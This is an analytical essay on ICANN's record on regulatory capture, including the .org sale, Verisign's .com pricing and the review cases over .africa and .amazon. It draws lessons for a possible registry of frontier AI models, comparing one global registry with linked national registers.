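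ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives the board's reasons for rejecting the sale of PIR, the .org registry. PIR would have had to repay debt that benefited the Internet Society, Ethos and other investors. The buyers' promises to .org's users relied on new, untested arrangements that ICANN would have had to enforce. The board said it did not object to for-profit registries or private equity in general.

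The Internet Society's chief executive complained that ICANN had taken too long and overstepped its role, according to CircleID's *ICANN Board Rejects the Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital* (2020). The complaint about ICANN's role had some merit, since a registry's debts have little to do with keeping names unique. But the contract required ICANN's consent, and a review of new owners would be of little use if it left out their finances.

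The refusal shows that the industry doesn't simply control ICANN. But ICANN refused two weeks after a threat from an official with legal power over it, so it is less clear how much credit ICANN deserves. A state may have protected the registry's independence from industry in this case.

*Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026) reports that PIR still hasn't raised .org prices. The for-profit company behind .info, which lost its cap at the same time, has raised its price from $10.84 to $19. Six yearly increases at the old cap of 10% would have taken .info to $19.20, so removing the caps has cost registrants little so far, but they are no longer protected against a sudden rise.

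### Verisign's hold on .com

Verisign has a much stronger position. It runs .com under a contract that entitles it to renewal unless it commits a serious breach, so it never has to bid against competitors. In mid-2026, .com and .net had 179.1 million of the world's 401.6 million domain names, or 45%, according to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026).

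On 1 November 2026 Verisign raised the wholesale price of a .com name from $10.26 to $10.97 a year. Murphy (2026) reports in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed* that this 7% increase was the most Verisign's terms with ICANN and the US Commerce Department allow. The increase adds $71 million to Verisign's yearly revenue for every 100 million names. Verisign can raise the price in each of the last four years of a six-year term, and raising it by the maximum each time would bring it to $13.42 by the end of the current term.

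Domain Name Wire's *VeriSign announces price increase* (2026) puts Verisign's 2025 operating margin at 68%. If that margin applies to .com, a name that sold for $10.26 cost Verisign about $3.28 to provide. Other domain endings compete for new customers, but a shop that has printed its .com address on its vans and invoices can't easily switch.

The American government has sometimes been stricter with Verisign than ICANN has. In 2012 ICANN approved a contract that allowed further price rises, but the Commerce Department froze the price at $7.85. The department lifted the freeze in 2018. ICANN accepted new increases in 2020, when Verisign also agreed to pay ICANN $20 million over five years for work on internet security. Capture could explain ICANN's decisions, but so could its long-held position that it isn't a price regulator, and the result for registrants is much the same either way.

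Evan Leibovitch, who takes part in ICANN's work on behalf of ordinary users, thinks its whole structure favours the industry. He wrote on an ICANN mailing list that its decision-making is a "smokescreen" for an industry that regulates itself (Leibovitch, 2025). He exempted the technical committees, which he thinks do their jobs well, and noted that only California's attorney general can hold ICANN to account from outside. The .org sale supports his point about the attorney general.

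An AI registry could avoid an entrenched operator like Verisign by putting the contract to run it out to tender every few years. ICANN has put large domains out to tender before. After a competition in 2002, .org moved from Verisign to the Public Interest Registry, and existing .org names kept working.

### How the Independent Review Process works

ICANN's main protection against bad decisions, whoever influenced them, is the Independent Review Process. A typical case goes like this:

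1. Someone harmed by a decision asks ICANN to reconsider it, and the two sides may try to settle.
2. If that fails, the person files a claim with the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, the international arm of the American Arbitration Association. The claim must show that ICANN broke its own articles or bylaws.
3. Each side chooses one panellist, and a third chairs the panel.
4. The panel studies the documents and may hear witnesses.
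5. It declares whether ICANN broke its rules and can recommend what should happen next.
6. ICANN's board considers the declaration and acts on it.

The parties should now choose panelists from a standing group, according to the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *IRP Standing Panel*. ICANN named the group's 12 members in September 2024, more than a decade after first promising to create it. None came from Asia or Latin America (Murphy, 2024, *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*).

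A review of ICANN is expensive. The panellists cost $403,467 in the .africa case and $314,591 in the .amazon case, according to Domaining Africa's *Amazon beats ICANN on .Amazon gTLD*. ICANN lost both cases and paid these fees, but each side had to pay its own lawyers. Only a company or a well-funded group can realistically seek a review, whereas a trademark owner can challenge a domain name for $1,500.

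### What winning brought in the .africa and .amazon cases

Sophia Bekele, an Ethiopian-born technology entrepreneur, says she had the idea for .africa in 2006. Her organisation, DotConnectAfrica, and ZA Central Registry, a South African non-profit, both applied for it in 2012. ICANN required the winner to have the support of 60% of the region's governments. The African Union's commission had endorsed Bekele's plan in 2009, but withdrew its support in 2010 and later backed ZA Central Registry.

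In April 2013 the committee of governments that advises ICANN objected to DotConnectAfrica's application without giving a reason. Its chair later explained, "We leave things unclear so we don't have conflict." ICANN's board accepted the advice and stopped the application. In July 2015 a review panel ruled that the board should have investigated first. The panel recommended that ICANN resume the evaluation, although ICANN had argued that the panel lacked the authority to recommend this. These findings are in ICANN's *Final Declaration* (2015).

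*DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (California Court of Appeal, 2021) describes what happened next. A week after the ruling, the board agreed to carry it out and to reimburse $198,046 of DotConnectAfrica's costs. The evaluators asked about the endorsements, and DotConnectAfrica insisted that its old letters were good enough. It failed the evaluation, and ICANN gave .africa to ZA Central Registry, which apparently had the support of all 55 African states.

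DotConnectAfrica could have requested a second review but sued instead. It lost because it had told the panel that its application barred it from going to court, and had won seven procedural advantages with that argument. The courts therefore never tried its claims of misconduct by ICANN's staff. The appeal court said the panel had found that ICANN acted in good faith. That overstates the panel's remark, which concerned only the positions each side had argued before it.

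Amazon's 2012 application for .amazon did better, scoring 41 points out of 41. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its people. The governments' committee advised against the application, again without giving a reason. In January 2014 an independent expert who didn't know about that advice rejected similar objections, finding no evidence that Amazon's long use of the name had harmed the region. ICANN's board followed the committee's advice and rejected the application that May.

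A panel overturned that decision in July 2017. According to the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017), the board had treated the governments' advice as conclusive when it should have judged for itself whether a good public reason existed. ICANN reopened the case, and its board cleared the way for .amazon in a May 2019 resolution, *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019). After Amazon had waited eight years, the name went live in 2020 over the objections of eight governments, as Domain Incite reported.

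Both panels found a form of capture by governments, because the board had followed governments' advice without examining the reasons for it. The problem was serious but rare, as by 2017 the committee had advised on fewer than 20 of more than 1,900 applications.

### The exchange between Sophia Bekele and Charles Mok

Bekele is harsher in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, arguing that the review process offers no meaningful remedy even to those who win, and that ICANN's talk of including every interest can hide capture. She cites the applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp, which won its review and $235,000 but did not get the names. The dispute over .persiangulf lasted 11 years and cost $274,000 in panel fees. The panel dismissed it in January 2026 because the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018. In *Estoppel Blocks Courts, Not History*, Bekele warns applicants in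 the 2026 round that they face the same traps.

A challenge by the registrar Namecheap to the end of price caps also supports her view. In December 2022 a panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws and been too secretive, but it recommended only a study and a new decision. *Briefing Materials 1* (ICANN, 2024) reports that the study found .org and .info lacked lasting market power. When Namecheap asked a second panel to bring the caps back, ICANN (2024) objected that this would exceed the panel's authority. Domain Incite reported that a California court backed the first panel's ruling but refused to force ICANN into talks about prices. Namecheap dropped its second case in November 2025.

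ICANN's record is better than Bekele suggests. Amazon and ICM Registry both got the names they wanted. ICM won the first review in 2010 and opened .xxx the next year. In the .africa case, ICANN did what the panel recommended, and DotConnectAfrica then failed a test it had known about from the start. ICANN has also fixed one defect she complains of. In 2015 its lawyer argued that reviews didn't cover staff conduct, but bylaws adopted in 2016 extended them to staff and officers and made the process binding.

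A claimant who wins can usually expect ICANN to make the decision again by the proper procedure. This remedy is real but slow, and it does little to help anyone who needs a particular result soon. For an AI developer, a new decision after two years would come too late, because newer models would already have replaced the one in dispute.

Bekele addressed her article to Charles Mok, the Stanford researcher who doubts that anyone wants "one world, one AI". She thought he was presenting ICANN as a model for AI. Mok replied in the comments on 7 March 2026 that ICANN cannot be the model because it was not designed to govern content, data, cybersecurity or digital markets. He accepted her examples and agreed that civil society's part in ICANN is imperfect. But he argued that ICANN had included civil society from the beginning, whereas governments and companies are making the rules for AI largely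 without civil society.

Bekele replied five days later that she had read Mok in good faith. She quoted a July 2024 post in which Mok called ICANN "another potential model", and welcomed the clarification. They ended up agreeing on the main question but still differed over whether ICANN's faults are flaws in a decent system or evidence that the design itself is bad. The cases above fit Mok's view somewhat better.

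### American power over ICANN

Before October 2016, ICANN needed the US Commerce Department's approval for every change to the root zone. The department could also award the contract for this work to another organization. In March 2012 it cancelled a tender because no bid met its requirements, and ICANN won the contract only on the second attempt.

The best-known case of political pressure was .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN was close to approving it in August 2005 when a US Commerce Department official asked for a delay, citing thousands of letters of protest. ICANN later rejected the application. Other governments had also objected, so American pressure may not have been decisive, but only the US government could veto changes to the root.

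The United States gave up that veto in 2016, but ICANN is still a Californian corporation. It has to answer to the state's attorney general, obey American courts and comply with American sanctions. It generally needs a licence from the US Treasury to sign a contract with a company in a country such as Iran.

American courts have so far been careful with this power. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked a court to seize its domain, .ir, as payment. An appeals court refused in August 2016, because the seizure would have harmed people who had nothing to do with the attacks. The American government supported ICANN in the case.

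Ordinary .com names have less protection, because Verisign, the .com registry, is in Virginia and obeys American court orders about them wherever the holder lives. In 2021 the Justice Department seized presstv.com, the address of an Iranian state broadcaster, which continued to operate under .ir.

American jurisdiction would matter more for an AI registry, because an American court could order a Californian registry to hand over its confidential test results. Moonshot would have good reason to withhold its results from such a registry, and OpenAI would have the same reason to withhold its own from one in Shanghai.

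### Smart Africa's plan for a council over AFRINIC

In Africa, the pressure for more government control came while the address registry, AFRINIC, was weak. Smart Africa, the alliance of states that offered to reform AFRINIC, proposed a Council of African Internet Governance Authorities, a body of regulators that would sit above the registry's elected board and supervise the registry. The Internet Governance Project describes the plan as little more than a set of slides that leaves the council's powers unclear and does not address the legal weaknesses that had paralysed AFRINIC.

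ICANN had signed a memorandum of understanding with Smart Africa, spent money on the work, and given the alliance access to ICANN meetings. Critics included a former chair of ICANN's committee of governments and ICANN's group for non-commercial users, which demanded an explanation. ICANN replied that it had only facilitated a process. The Internet Governance Project finds this unconvincing and suggests that ICANN wanted the goodwill of African governments.

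It is less clear that Smart Africa captured the board that AFRINIC's members elected in September 2025. All but one of the candidates it endorsed won seats, but so did all eight candidates endorsed by South Africa's association of internet providers. The two lists differed by one name, and Smart Africa's losing candidate was the one closest to it. Amin Dayekh, an AFRINIC member who owns an internet provider, is more suspicious. He says Smart Africa circulated a "toolkit" of preferred candidates in April 2025. Two groups can back the same well-known people for different reasons, so the overlap between the lists doesn't show who influenced whom.

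Minutes of the meetings would be better evidence. In *Request for Clarification Regarding Reported April 2025 Smart Africa Meeting on AFRINIC*, Dayekh (2026) asked ICANN whether any of its people had attended, what papers they had received and whether they had seen the toolkit in advance. He stressed that he was making no allegation.

ICANN's support for the plan is troubling even if the council is never created. ICANN spent years freeing itself from one government's oversight, then helped an alliance of governments that wanted oversight of another registry. If an AI registry got into financial or legal trouble, governments could likewise offer help as a way to gain oversight of it.

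### Why frontier AI makes capture more likely

Industry would have more influence over an AI registry than over ICANN. Engineers can learn how the DNS works from published standards, but only a few companies know how to train a frontier model, and they keep much of that knowledge secret. A registry would need to hire their former employees, or ask the companies themselves, to learn what a worrying test result looks like. Staff who hoped to return to a developer would have a reason to treat that developer leniently.

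The small number of developers also gives each one more influence over the registry. If five of them paid equal fees, a registry that lost one would lose a fifth of its income. Most of ICANN's two thousand registrars each contribute so little that losing one would barely affect its income. Fees set by law, and a rule that senior staff can't join a registered developer for two years after leaving, would reduce both problems. The employment rule would make it harder to recruit experts, who could earn far more elsewhere.

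Mok argues on CircleID that AI policy is captured from the start. He says government policy serves the AI companies in the United States, while in China it brings them under government control. If he is right, moving a registry from industry to a government would change who influences it but would not make it independent.

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* deals with these risks directly. It calls for the European Union to start a global body with a registry of APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software reaches a model. An operator that broke the rules would lose its listing and its access keys. ICANN would help create a domain ending, .aiapi, for registered interfaces.

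Bayer expects powerful states and leading companies to try to dominate the organisation. States would therefore have a veto over its basic standards but not over technical enforcement. Companies would help to regulate the interfaces but could not define the categories of risk on their own. Seats would rotate, and those affected could appeal. The division of powers is sensible, but a state could use its veto to block any standard its own developers disliked. The developers also issue the access keys, so the registry would need their cooperation to withdraw a key.

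### The Paris Call and the positions of rival states

Recent diplomacy suggests that the most important states would not join a strong global registry. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

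Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A shared register could be part of such a framework, but the UN can't make its strongest members adopt one.

The American government has been hostile to the idea. Bekele reports that its delegation rejected "global governance of AI" at a summit in India in February 2026. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

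China is more open to an international body, provided China has a large role in running it. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, possibly based in Shanghai. Both countries were among the 88 signatories of the declaration from the Indian summit, which Bekele says dealt with wider access to AI. They are evidently willing to sign a joint statement of aims, but letting a common registry suspend one of their models would be a much larger concession.

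### One global registry or linked national ones

Country-code domains show how rivals can share a system of identifiers without accepting each other's rules. Postel took the two-letter codes from a list kept by the International Organization for Standardization, so he never had to decide which places counted as countries. Each domain's manager sets the conditions for registering a name. China can demand proof of identity for a .cn name while another country asks for almost nothing, and both kinds of name work everywhere. ICANN's limited role in these domains also helped it stay neutral when Ukraine asked it to remove .ru during the war with Russia.

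Linked AI registers could work similarly. A central office would give each country a prefix and define the format of an entry, so that CN-0031-0007 might identify the seventh model of the thirty-first developer on China's register. Each country would decide which models to admit. Other registers would link to the original entry and receive a notice if the model's home register suspended it.

| | One global registry | Linked national registers |
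|---|---|---|
| Who admits and removes models | One body, under one set of rules | Each country, under its own law |
| Reach of a captured registry | Every entry | Mostly one country's entries |
| Source of enforcement | Contracts, unless states pass laws to help | Each country's regulators and courts |
| Filings for a model sold in 30 countries | One | One if all accept it, up to 30 if none do |
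| Main weakness | Rival states stay out | Developers pick the laxest register |

The best argument for linked registers is that they limit the damage from capture. In 2024 Afghanistan's Taliban government took away queer.af, the address of a small social network. It could do so because it controlled .af, but it had no power over .org or .com. A government that captured a single global AI registry could remove foreign models as well as domestic ones.

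National registers are also easier to start, because New York, the European Union and China already have laws to build on. A common format would spare governments much negotiation. Thirty countries would need 435 bilateral agreements to recognise each other's entries, but each would have to adopt a shared standard only once.

The least strict register could undermine the others. Tokelau, a Pacific territory with fewer than 2,000 people, let a private company give away .tk names for free. The domain became one of the largest in the world and was popular with criminals. Other countries had to accept it because DNS resolvers everywhere use the same root. AI registers would be less tightly linked, so a country could accept the format of a foreign entry but bar its companies from using the model until its own regulators had checked it.

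The operators of linked registers would also have to agree on how much to share. The identifier, the developer's name and whether the model is suspended could be public. Test results could stay with the home regulator, which would make it easier for China and the United States to take part. But each country would have to decide how far to trust the other's entries without seeing the evidence behind them. China might not learn of a dangerous flaw in an American model until the American register's operator sent a suspension notice, which it could choose not to do.
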